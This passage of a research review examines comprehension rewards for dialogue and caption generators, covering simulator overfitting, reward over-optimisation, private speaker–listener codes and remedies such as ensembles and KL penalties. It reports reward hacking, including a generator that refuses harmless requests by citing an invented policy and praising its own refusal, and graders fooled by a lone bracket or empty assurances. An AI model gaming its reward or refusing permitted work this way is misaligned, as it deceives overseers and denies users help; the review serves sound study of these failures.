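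Removing the previous exchange from GenPPN's input raised F1 for ANTOR from 80.08 to 85.11, the highest in the study, but lowered success from 75.20 to 73.24. Without that exchange, the model can only express the act it was given, which is all that F1 requires. Seeing the exchange sometimes lets it leave out part of the act, as the Kymmoy caller needed.

### Trials with people

The same simulator supplied the reward and scored these dialogues, so GenPPN might have learned to produce responses that work for the simulator but not for people. To test this, Ohashi and Higashinaka recruited crowd workers to complete tasks using either SC-LSTM alone or SC-LSTM with GenPPN. Each person held one dialogue of up to 20 turns. The goals were harder than in most of the simulations because each covered three domains, such as a hotel, a restaurant and a train.

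| | SC-LSTM | With GenPPN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 50 |
| Task success (%) | 33.3 | 52.0 |
| Turns | 17.72 | 15.08 |
| System's understanding (out of 5) | 4.09 | 4.04 |
| Appropriateness of replies (out of 5) | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.98 |

The rise in success, 18.7 points, almost equals the 19 points in simulation. Ohashi and Higashinaka report it as significant at the 5 per cent level, but they used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired results, such as the same person trying both systems, and here different people tried each one. An ordinary test for two separate groups gives a probability of about 5.4 per cent that chance alone would produce a gap this large, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The result is encouraging but needs a larger trial to confirm it.

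It also leaves open what helped, because the human trial didn't include an untrained rewriter or one trained on F1 alone. SC-LSTM dates from 2015 and was the weakest generator in the study, and GenPPN used a much larger language model, Alpaca, to rewrite its output. Alpaca might have repaired some of the same broken sentences without further training. In simulation, task success started low and rose during training, so the reinforcement learning clearly mattered there.

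With GenPPN, more people completed the task but their satisfaction ratings did not improve, so a developer looking at satisfaction alone would have seen no reason to use it. Ohashi and Higashinaka find this result reasonable, because the reward covered only task completion, and they take it as a sign that GenPPN did not rely on unnatural sentences. Some callers were satisfied even though they left without their booking, which also fits the earlier evidence that ratings can miss differences in comprehension.

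Their 2022 networks for the other three modules had a less even record with people. About 40 crowd workers tried each of five systems, all with the same template generator:

| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added networks | 43.3 | 39.0 |
| Network for understanding | 62.2 | 53.7 |
| Network for state tracking | 47.9 | 60.0 |
| Network for policy | 65.8 | 62.5 |
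| All three | 66.1 | 57.5 |

The state-tracking network seemed almost useless in simulation but ranked second with people. The set of three fell from first in simulation to third with people. Ohashi and Higashinaka suspect that the network for understanding had overfitted to the simulator, learning corrections that suited the simulator's template replies but not real callers' wording. They tested only the best score on each measure for significance. The policy network's 62.5 per cent was significant, but the test did not correct for picking the best of four scores.

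### Dropping the comprehension reward

In 2025, *Universal Post-Processing Networks for Joint Optimization of Modules in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* rewarded the system only for the dialogue's outcome. The method, UniPPN, uses one language model to rewrite the output of every module, whether labels or a sentence. The reward no longer depends on comparing intended and understood acts. A simulated caller's misunderstanding of a sentence lowers the reward only if it harms the rest of the dialogue.

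Using only the dialogue's outcome as the reward had worked badly for GenPPN, so UniPPN assigns credit step by step. It treats each module's output as a step and estimates the final reward from that point. A dialogue of eight turns with four modules has 32 steps. If the estimated chance of success rises from 50 to 70 per cent after the model rewrites a sentence, that step gets the credit, even if the dialogue later fails for another reason. ANTOR's value function does the same for the words within a sentence.

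The comparison below covers one system. The older networks were used together, with the 2022 type applied to understanding, state tracking and policy, and GenPPN applied to the generator.

| | Success in simulation (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added networks | 69.2 | 46.5 |
| Older networks | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| UniPPN | 89.4 | 54.2 |

Ohashi and Higashinaka conclude that UniPPN outperforms the older networks both in simulation and with people. The simulated gain of 20 points shrank to 7.7 points with people. A trial would need more than 300 people per system for a 7.7-point gap to be statistically significant, and about 140 for the 11.7-point gap between UniPPN and the older networks. Neither gap would be significant with groups of 50, as in the GenPPN trial.

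The older networks' poor result can't be attributed to the comprehension reward just because UniPPN dropped it and did better. Only GenPPN, one of the four older networks, used that reward. The other three learned from success and the number of turns, and one of them was already suspected of overfitting. Four separately designed networks may also interfere with one another in ways that a single model avoids. The fall from 46.5 to 42.5 per cent is small enough to be chance. A fairer test would compare UniPPN with and without a comprehension reward for the generator's sentences, in dialogues with people.

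Ohashi has since turned towards spoken dialogue. Ohashi's CV (2026) lists two journal articles on ANTOR's subject and the post-processing networks, but no conference paper on the networks after UniPPN. The more recent conference papers are on Japanese systems in which both sides can speak at once.

In a later experiment by another group, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several assistants by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and tested the assistants with real people. Some simulators were language models instructed to play a user, and another had been trained on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator did best. Giving the role-playing models more realistic personas narrowed the gap but did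 not close it, and making them larger did not help. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators also did badly when they were tested with a different simulator.

These were general assistants rather than booking systems, and the simulators differed in how they wrote as well as how they understood. Still, the result suggests training GenPPN with a simulator that has learned from human callers' replies, while keeping its reward the same. During reinforcement learning, GenPPN received only template replies from a rule-based caller, and the new simulator would give it practice with the wording it encounters in use.

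## How can a generator satisfy the model without being understood by people?

A sentence generator can learn habits that suit only its comprehension model, just as an assistant can learn habits that work only with the simulator it trained on. The model's score for a sentence reflects how well people would understand it, plus some error. The longer the generator is trained to get high scores, the more overrated sentences it is likely to produce.

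Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose that a sentence's true clarity X and the model's error Z are independent and normally distributed around zero. Among sentences with a score of s, the average true clarity is then

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the random error in the model's scores varies as much as people's actual understanding, half of any gain in score is real. People still benefit from more training, but less than the scores suggest. Random error of this simple kind therefore can't explain why people understand a generator less and less while its score keeps rising. More likely, the generator has started producing a type of sentence that the model regularly overrates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this stage, when a higher score on the substitute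 measure brings a lower score on the true one.

### Where the model and a person part ways

The comprehension model can overrate sentences that are unlike its training data. A classifier that has to choose between restaurants, hotels and trains will choose one even when the text is nonsense. It may also assign high confidence to that choice, because every example in its training data belonged to one of those categories.

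A generator can also satisfy the model with garbled text if the model relies on trigger words. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in the input to BERT-based classifiers, and on many tasks 75 to 90 per cent of the correct predictions stayed the same. A classifier that judges whether a review is favourable can rely on the word "wonderful" wherever it appears. ANTOR's BERT module may have relied on "recommend" in the same way to identify a sentence's purpose. Its slot tagging probably depends more on word order, since the words of a restaurant's name have to be next to each other. Removing words can also have little effect. When Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) deleted the function words from passages in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, a question-answering model did only slightly worse on them.

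Some content has no effect on the score because the model has no label for it, such as the claim that all 21 restaurants welcome dogs. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) trained a speaker to describe an object in a photograph, marked for the speaker with a red box. One version described a bowl of sauce correctly and then added that the bowl was "highlighted by a red box". The remark is useless to a listener who has to find the bowl. But the listener model's only output was a point in the picture, so the remark did not lower the score as long as the point landed on the bowl.

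Finally, a model may correctly understand text that people can't. The same listener model had learned to work with coordinates, and one trained speaker occasionally gave a pair of coordinates instead of a description. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem in the newest language models, which often use constructions that English grammar allows but people rarely use and find hard to follow. A comprehension model that processes such sentences without difficulty gives them full reward, because the reward doesn't account for the effort a person needs to read them.

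### Fifty-one thousand words for three shapes

The clearest experiment on confidence in unfamiliar text is in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021). It used a reference game with three simple pictures of coloured shapes, in which the speaker could produce up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). If the target is a red circle and another picture has a red square, "the red shape" fits both pictures, while "the red circle" fits only the target.

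The listener is a neural network trained on 15,000 games with correct captions and then frozen. It turns each picture and each utterance into a vector, scores how well the utterance's vector matches each picture's, and converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the target. The objective has no other term, so the speaker isn't rewarded for staying close to human captions.

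Speaker and listener had only the 15 tokens that occur in the captions in one condition, and GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens in the other. Wang and colleagues used the larger vocabulary because they hoped to use GPT-2 as the speaker later. The listener learned from captions in both conditions, so with the larger vocabulary its training included almost none of the tokens available to the speaker. The table gives success rates on new games, both with the listener that supplied the reward and with a held-out comprehension model trained separately on other games. Guessing would succeed 33 per cent of the time.

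| Vocabulary | Training listener (%) | Held-out listener (%) | Share of tokens that occur in captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| About 51,000 tokens | 94 | 36 | 1 |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker was almost perfect with one listener but useless with another. New games did not reveal the problem, because the speaker's code worked in any game with the same listener.

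Such a code could arise because the listener has a vector even for tokens that never occur in training. The program set these vectors at random when it created the network. Some will happen to match pictures of circles, or of red things, and the speaker can use their tokens consistently for those pictures. A second listener has different random vectors, so the code would not work with it. The speaker was also unlikely to find the sensible words first, since they make up only one token in 3,400.

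The small vocabulary did not remove the problem entirely. Even when the speaker could use only relevant words, its success fell by 10 points with the held-out listener.

### Testing the listener's confidence

Wang and colleagues blame poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right in about 80 per cent of the cases where it reports 80 per cent confidence. They measured the listener's uncertainty about an utterance u by its entropy,

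H = −Σ L(t | u) · log L(t | u)

where L(t | u) is the probability that the listener gives to picture t and the sum runs over the three pictures. Entropy is zero when one picture gets all the probability and log 3, or about 1.10, when all three get the same. An ideal listener would be close to zero for a true caption and close to 1.10 for an utterance with no relevant words.

The test used three sorts of utterance: real captions, the output of a better-trained speaker with about half its tokens relevant, and the output of the failed speaker with none relevant. The single listener had very low entropy even on the last sort. This fits the diagnosis, but the test is not fully independent, because the failed speaker had learned to produce exactly the utterances that make a listener of this type confident. Strings of random tokens would have shown more clearly whether the listener is overconfident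 about unfamiliar text in general or only about strings that a speaker has searched out.

### Why disagreement is a warning

The remedy was to replace the single listener with the average of several:

L(t | u) = (1/n) · Σ Lⱼ(t | u)

Each listener in such an ensemble started from its own random values, learned from its own set of games and reached at least 92 per cent accuracy. Training made the listeners respond in the same way to "red" and "circle", but nothing made their responses to the other 51,000 tokens match.

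Suppose three listeners hear a token none of them has learned, and each is 98 per cent confident in a different picture. The average of their predictions gives each picture a probability of one third. Each listener's prediction has an entropy of about 0.11, while the average has the maximum entropy of 1.10. The speaker's reward for that token is log(1/3), or −1.10. The reward for "red circle", which all three listeners interpret correctly with 98 per cent confidence, is −0.02, so the speaker now has a reason to use ordinary words.

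Many listeners can be needed because a smaller number may agree by chance. If each listener in effect guesses the meaning of an unknown token, all ten in an ensemble will pick the target for about one token in 59,000. A vocabulary of 51,000 will therefore contain roughly one such token in any given game. With 30 listeners, all of them will pick the target for about one token in 200 trillion.

In the experiment, the gap between training listeners and held-out listeners narrowed as the ensemble grew to 10, 20 and 30 members. With 30 members, the share of relevant tokens rose from 1 to 48 per cent.

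Wang and colleagues also tried dropout, which takes less compute. It runs a single listener several times with a random tenth of its units switched off and averages the results. This didn't help, even with more runs or with up to 30 per cent of the units switched off. That is probably because every run uses the same vector for an unknown token, so the listener misinterprets it in much the same way each time.

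The ensemble only partly solved the problem. Half the speaker's tokens still had nothing to do with shapes or colours, and the relevant ones tended to repeat. Relevant tokens can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that "red green shape" would count as fully relevant for a picture of a red shape. The first word of the speaker's utterances scored hardly any closer in meaning to the real captions than before. The held-out players were all neural networks, so the experiment didn't test whether a person could have played the game with this speaker.

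### Mistakes that every listener makes

A booking system could also use an ensemble, for instance by averaging rewards from MILU and BERT modules, but both modules learned from the same labelled corpus. If both learned from the labels that "recommend" marks a recommendation, they will agree about it whether or not that is correct. Several modules built on the same version of BERT have even more in common, because they start with identical vectors for every word, including words that never occur in the booking data. The listeners in the shapes game disagreed about unknown tokens because they had no such shared starting vectors.

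Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much a reward model's pretraining matters. Their reward models predicted human preferences rather than understanding, so the evidence is only analogous. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. They used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a bigger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The bigger model scored the pick above the ordinary summary 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble of five from the same pretrained copy, and 90 per cent with an ensemble of five from different copies.

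Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Assistants trained on them wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries and left out numbers, since a summary without numbers has fewer chances to be wrong. A comprehension reward like ANTOR's would penalise leaving out the numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but can underestimate it for text far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

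The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the effective number of models in an ensemble as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Thirty models with uncorrelated errors count as thirty. If the correlation is 0.3, they count as about three, and adding more models would not raise the effective number above about 3.3.

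Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between models. If every model overrates a sentence's clarity by the same amount, their scores agree perfectly, just as they would if the sentence were that clear. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, so a designer needs some outside measure of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the result of training on it approaches the best possible one, but mistakes that the models share remain.

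### A listener that gave no reward

A held-out comprehension model requires almost no extra resources to use, and it immediately revealed the private code in the shapes game. But it can detect only blind spots it does not share with the model used in training.

Wright and Suhr's experiment allows a direct comparison with people. The speaker and listener were both versions of Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text. In the setups compared here, the listener chose an object based on the description and pointed to it, and the speaker's reward depended on where the listener pointed. The held-out listener was a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. People heard the descriptions from a speech synthesiser and clicked on the picture.

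| What the reward favoured | Success with held-out model (%) | Success with people (%) | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.7 | 75.2 | 15.4 |
| Pointing to the target at the end | 61.9 | 86.0 | 18.1 |
| Each word that moved the point closer | 52.1 | 73.9 | 4.4 |
| Only the words up to the first hit | 46.2 | 66.8 | 2.0 |

The held-out model and the people took different tests, so percentages are comparable only within a column. The plain reward for success made descriptions much clearer to people, which is good direct evidence that a comprehension reward can work. With the reward for each helpful word, success rose by more than 6 points with the held-out model but fell slightly with people, by an amount that could be chance. A developer who relied on the held-out model would have reported an improvement that people did not experience.

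Part of the reason was that more than half of that speaker's descriptions contained double spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word, which disrupted the speech synthesiser. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener model more chances to find the target. They also built a listener that predicts where people look as they hear a description, reasoning that it should understand only descriptions that people understand. One speaker trained with it reached 80 per cent success with people in 9.5 words. Its descriptions were shorter and clearer than the untrained model's, though less clear than those in the second row.

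Held-out tests fail most completely when different models understand the same unreadable text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings from which two language models could reconstruct a given sentence. They scored each string by the log probability that the models gave to the original sentence. This score is a comprehension reward, although they used it to edit one string at a time and not to train a generator. The search began with the sentence's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and changed one token at a time. A sentence about a 20 per cent rise in the share price of GoldMine, an invented company, became a jumble of brackets, program code and German words that still contained "stock", "20%" and the company's name.

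Five other models then answered questions about sentences of this kind. They were right 98 per cent of the time with the original sentences, 80 per cent with the unreadable strings and 54 per cent with the words merely shuffled among symbols. The search had therefore added something that models in general could use, even those not involved in it, and all five would have accepted text that no caller could follow.

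Earlier work on prompts, the instructions that people give to language models, also found text that works on models but makes little sense to people. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that make a model do a task well, and many of the best were gibberish that still worked on other models. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested 100 unreadable prompts on models other than the one used to find them. On all but one of those models, more than half the prompts produced replies that got the top rating for faithfulness to the original request. These prompts are a looser parallel to a generator's text because they only had to produce a certain behaviour.

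A comprehension model's internal activations might still show that an utterance is unlike ordinary language. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimized prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rare nouns, and that a small set of a model's internal activations is enough to distinguish them from ordinary language. A designer could therefore reject a suspicious utterance even when the model recovers its meaning.

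That check would not catch deception in plain English. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained generators on scores from language models that grade answers. One generator learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred this generator's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90 per cent of the time. The trick would not work directly on ANTOR, because an NLU module compares triples, and self-praise in the text would not raise the score.

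### When more training makes things worse

Researchers have studied over-optimisation mostly with models that grade or rank answers, so their results apply to comprehension rewards only by analogy. In the standard experiment, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its "gold" judgements. They then optimised a generator on a smaller model's score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

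They described the gold score by the generator's distance d from its starting point, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

- choosing the best of n candidates: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The first formula, fitted to results with up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted those with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores.

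One of Wright and Suhr's speakers, trained with a comprehension reward, followed a similar course. Without the KL penalty, its reward was higher late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and its results with the held-out model got worse. Nobody has published measurements of human understanding at intervals during ANTOR's training, so it is unclear whether its 60 rounds end before or after that understanding peaks.

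Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which blind spot a generator finds first when a model grades its answers to mathematical problems. One grader accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer to 63 per cent of the problems. For each such trick, the researchers multiplied how often the generator produced it before being trained against the grader by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs in which the generator learned to cheat, it first learned the trick with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone predicted the first trick in only 6 of those runs. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the generator's earlier training because it hardly ever produced them by itself, and without this it did not learn to cheat within 300 steps.

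If the same rule holds for comprehension rewards, it explains why ANTOR's published sentences look so different from the code in the shapes game. Suppose the reference generator uses a misleading phrase once in 200 utterances, and the module overrates it 60 per cent of the time. With 1,024 utterances per round, the phrase gets about three undeserved rewards each round. A string of nonsense produced once in a million utterances would get one in about 1,000 rounds, even if the module overrated it every time. A generator that starts from imitation is therefore more likely to find a nearly normal sentence with a trigger word than gibberish. The speaker in the shapes game did not start from imitation, and almost everything it could try was nonsense.

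In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a generator to solve school mathematics problems. Its reward was the log probability that a language model answered "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but after much longer training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the grader the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented it.

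A comprehension reward already has the correct meaning for every sentence but no record of what a person would take the sentence to mean, so the equivalent of that 1 per cent would be human readings of some of the generated sentences. For ANTOR, this would come to about 600 utterances, or less than two hours of listening at ten seconds each. The share might need to be larger, though, because ANTOR's reward before the KL penalty never falls below zero, whereas a log probability can fall so low that one exposed trick greatly reduces the generator's reward. If people checked only 1 per cent of cases, a phrase that fooled the module but failed every human check would still keep 99 per cent of its value under a reward like ANTOR's.

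## Does keeping the language natural prevent private meanings?

Human readings are slow to collect, so designers also try to prevent private meanings by keeping the generator's wording close to what people write. A KL penalty does this during training, while reranking chooses among sentences from a model trained only to imitate people. Both methods assume that an ordinary English sentence will mean the same to the listener model as it does to a person. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested both methods with human listeners.

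### Describing one of two scenes

In their game, a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener has to pick it out. Many of the scenes show two children called Mike and Jenny, and each scene has about six human captions. In the difficult set, the two scenes are similar. When a person sent a random human caption of the target without seeing the other scene, human listeners chose correctly 81 per cent of the time. When the person could see both scenes and pick the most helpful caption, accuracy rose to 97 per cent.

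Lazaridou and colleagues compared several ways of building the speaker:

- Reward only: the speaker starts with no language and learns to send up to ten symbols from a set of 100 meaningless ones.
- Captioning: the speaker imitates human captions and gets no reward.
- Reward tuning: training starts from the captioning model and adjusts its weights to earn reward, with or without a KL penalty.
- Mixed training: the speaker learns from human captions and from the reward at the same time.
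- Noisy-channel reranking: the captioning model stays as it is and proposes 20 descriptions. The speaker multiplies each one's probability under that model by an estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the right scene, and learns this estimate from the reward.

The reward came from a listener model that learned together with the speaker. A second listener model, the fixed listener, had learned beforehand from human captions and served here only as a test. People judged 400 descriptions from each speaker. These are the results for the difficult pairs:

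| Speaker | Listener trained with it (%) | Fixed listener (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98 | – | 50 |
| Captioning | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Reward tuning, no KL penalty | 82 | 63 | 62 |
| Reward tuning, KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Mixed training, little weight on captions | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Noisy-channel reranking | 83 | 84 | 86 |

The reward-only speaker and its listener developed a nearly perfect code, but people could only guess what it meant. Reward tuning without the penalty lowered the captioning model's score with people by 16 points, and adding the penalty recovered 7 of them. The penalised speaker still scored 9 points lower with people than the model it started from, but it scored higher with both listener models, so a developer who had only the listener models' scores would have concluded that the training had helped.

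The 9-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although people judged the two speakers in separate sessions. The tuned speaker never saw the other scene, so it could learn only general habits of description. That explains why it gained little, but not why people understood it less than before.

The reranker did significantly better than the captioning model. It almost matched a program that picked the most distinctive human caption and scored 87 per cent with people.

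### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three kinds. One is structural drift, a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measured by the log probability that an ordinary language model assigns to a message. The captioning model's messages averaged −8.6. Messages from the speaker trained without a KL penalty averaged −442, and one of them began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, the average was −11.8.

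Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, so that a message no longer fits the target. The two measures of it are the message's log probability under a model that also sees the picture and the share of the message's words that occur in the human captions. One reranking speaker used "tree" for the ground and produced "the tent is in the tree". The KL-penalised speaker described the same scene as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but wrong about where Mike is.

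In pragmatic drift, the listener model interprets a message differently from a person. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by comparing people's success with that of the listener trained with the speaker. The listener scored 10 points higher than people on messages from the KL-penalised speaker and 3 points lower on messages from the noisy-channel reranker.

The first two kinds are easier to monitor because a program can compute them without asking anyone, but they don't reliably predict human understanding. Word overlap significantly predicted whether people would succeed for six of the nine speakers tested this way, while the log probability given the picture did so for none.

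### "Mike has a hat"

A gap between the listener and people could also come from bad grammar or false statements. Lazaridou and colleagues ruled out both causes in a further experiment by letting the speaker choose only among human captions of the target scene, which were fluent and true. The listener again learned alongside the speaker. The experiment had three versions, which differed in whether training could also change the networks that process the pictures.

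| What training could change | Listener (%) | People (%) | Listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker ranks captions | 88 | 92 | −4 |
| Also the speaker's picture network | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| Also both picture networks | 96 | 88 | +8 |

The more the two models could change together, the more the listener outperformed people at picking the right scene. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had taken on an extra meaning for the pair, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture had darker pixels.

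Of the 12-point swing, 8 points came from the listener improving and 4 from people doing worse. If people again judged 400 descriptions per version, their 4-point drop is only about twice its standard error. They still did better than the 81 per cent that human listeners scored with random captions. The messages remained useful to people, but the private meanings made the listener's score a misleading measure of progress.

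A KL penalty would do little to prevent this. Suppose two captions fit both scenes and the captioning model is equally likely to produce either. The speaker could always use the first caption when the target is the darker scene and the second when it is the brighter one. The penalty for always choosing one of two equally likely sentences is log 2, or 0.69, before weighting and 0.07 after weighting by ANTOR's β of 0.1. If a correct choice earns 1 point, this code raises the average reward from 0.5 to 1. A filter that checks sentences one at a time would miss the code too, since each sentence is ordinary English and true.

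### A listener that does not learn

A private code requires a listener that learns it, and ANTOR's NLU module stays fixed during training. But Stöpler and colleagues note that a generator can still exploit a fixed listener's existing mistakes.

Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers using rewards from the fixed listener. The table compares them with the versions trained alongside a learning listener. The plain reranker is like the noisy-channel reranker, but it scores descriptions without estimating the listener's choice or using the captioning model's probabilities.

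| Speaker | Fixed listener, before → after (%) | People, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tuning, KL penalty | 77 → 81 | 69 → 75 |
| Mixed training | 71 → 80 | 71 → 68 |
| Plain reranker | 81 → 93 | 81 → 86 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 84 → 88 | 86 → 87 |

People understood three of the four speakers better when the listener was fixed, so fixing the listener does seem to help. The KL-penalised speaker gained the most, but at 75 per cent it was still no better than the captioning model, at 78 per cent.

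The fixed listener's scores also became less trustworthy once they served as the reward. For the plain reranker, the listener and people both scored 81 per cent. After training, the listener's score rose by 12 points and people's by only 5. With mixed training, the listener's score rose by 9 points while people did slightly worse. The remaining gap can't be a code that the two models developed together, because only the speaker was learning. It more likely comes from descriptions that the fixed listener happened to interpret correctly and people did not. An ensemble of listeners can partly reduce this kind of error.

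The fixed listener was more useful as a held-out test. The unpenalised speaker scored 63 per cent with it, almost the same as with people, but 82 per cent with the listener it had trained with. However, the fixed listener overestimated the KL-penalised speaker's score by 8 points.

### Checking words against pictures

Another remedy is to add a second source of meaning to the reward. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) uses a translation game in which one model turns a French picture caption into English and a second turns that English into German. Both models learn, and the first model's reward is the log probability that the second gives to the correct German sentence. The captions also exist in English, so BLEU can measure how far the first model's output has moved from normal English.

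Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the reward. The first was the message's log probability under an English language model. The second used a model trained on human captions to match captions to pictures, and it rewarded messages that identified the picture described by the French caption.

| Training | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 27.2 | 16.3 |
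| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With language model | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| With language model and picture matching | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With the basic reward, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One model began to use "punk" for "child" and did so in 15 of the 35 test captions whose English version contains "child". The second model still translated "punk" as the German "Kind". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the two models must have developed this meaning during the game.

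The language model mostly repaired the grammar. With it, the messages reproduced 72 per cent of the uses of "the", "a" and similar words in the English captions, up from 57 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the verbs, up from 17. Adding picture matching raised the share of verbs to 26 per cent. Lee and colleagues still saw a few swapped words like "punk" with the language model alone, but none after they added picture matching.

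The picture-matching model is a second comprehension model, which learned to link words and pictures from human captions. If the speaker uses "punk" for a child, this model will probably fail to find the right picture, whatever the German translator has learned. But it would not penalise every private meaning, because "Mike has a hat" matches a picture of Mike in a hat even if the speaker is using the sentence to convey something else.

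### Learning the language again

Seeded iterated learning does not need pictures. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, based it on a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The speaker is called the student, and training repeats these steps:

1. Copy the student and its listener to make a teacher pair.
2. Train the teacher pair on the reward for a limited number of steps.
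3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many examples.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Adjust the student's listener to the new messages.

The limit in step 4 is important because a student with little time to learn picks up regular patterns more easily than the teacher's oddities. When Lu and colleagues had the student copy the teacher's full probabilities for every word in a simpler game, longer imitation preserved the original language less well.

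Lu and colleagues tested iterated learning on Lee and colleagues' translation game. Ordinary reward training improved the German by 11.3 BLEU points but lowered the English by 10.2. Iterated learning improved the German by 12.6 points and kept the English at its original level. When Lu and colleagues stopped iterated learning partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English began to deteriorate at once, so the student model was still susceptible to drift.

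A common alternative is to keep training on human examples alongside the reward. With enough weight on those examples, the English scored up to 1.2 points higher than with iterated learning, but the German scored 3.6 points lower. In a follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, the same researchers report that this alternative can collapse late in training, while iterated learning leaves the model worse at predicting human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

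Iterated learning protected fluency better than meaning. The messages became 11 per cent more natural by a language model's measure, but a picture-matching model identified the right picture no more often than before. Some messages were fluent but wrong, and the English still drifted when rare words came up. Imitation also has no obvious way to remove a private meaning that the teacher uses consistently, because the student learns consistent patterns most easily. Neither translation study tested the messages with people.

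### Natural English that helps nobody

The reward can also favour unhelpful messages even when there is no private code. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) rewarded a speaker when one listener identified a picture and another did not. Their method, listener subtraction, sets the reward to the first listener's accuracy minus the second's. They froze both listeners and, to limit drift, trained only a small adapter between the speaker's picture network and its language model.

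In one version, the first listener saw pictures in colour and the second saw them in grey. With coloured pictures of clothes, the speaker stopped naming the garments and used only colour words. Many of these words were wrong at first, but they became more accurate with further training. Fluency, as measured by an independent language model, fell only a little.

On ordinary photographs, the speaker went from descriptions such as "person in front of a bicycle" to ones like "red and white". Its reward rose, but both listeners identified far fewer pictures than at the start. This can happen because the reward is the difference between the two listeners' success rates. Suppose a full description lets them succeed 95 and 90 per cent of the time, which gives a reward of 5 points. A vague mention of colours that lowers those rates to 60 and 30 per cent would give a reward of 30.

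Anyone could understand "red and white" without a codebook. The speaker had adapted to a real difference between its listeners, as Singh and colleagues intended, and its English had stayed fairly natural. Accuracy fell because of the reward itself, which a KL penalty or a frozen listener can't correct. An ordinary comprehension reward would have penalised the vaguer descriptions, because it doesn't subtract a second listener's score.

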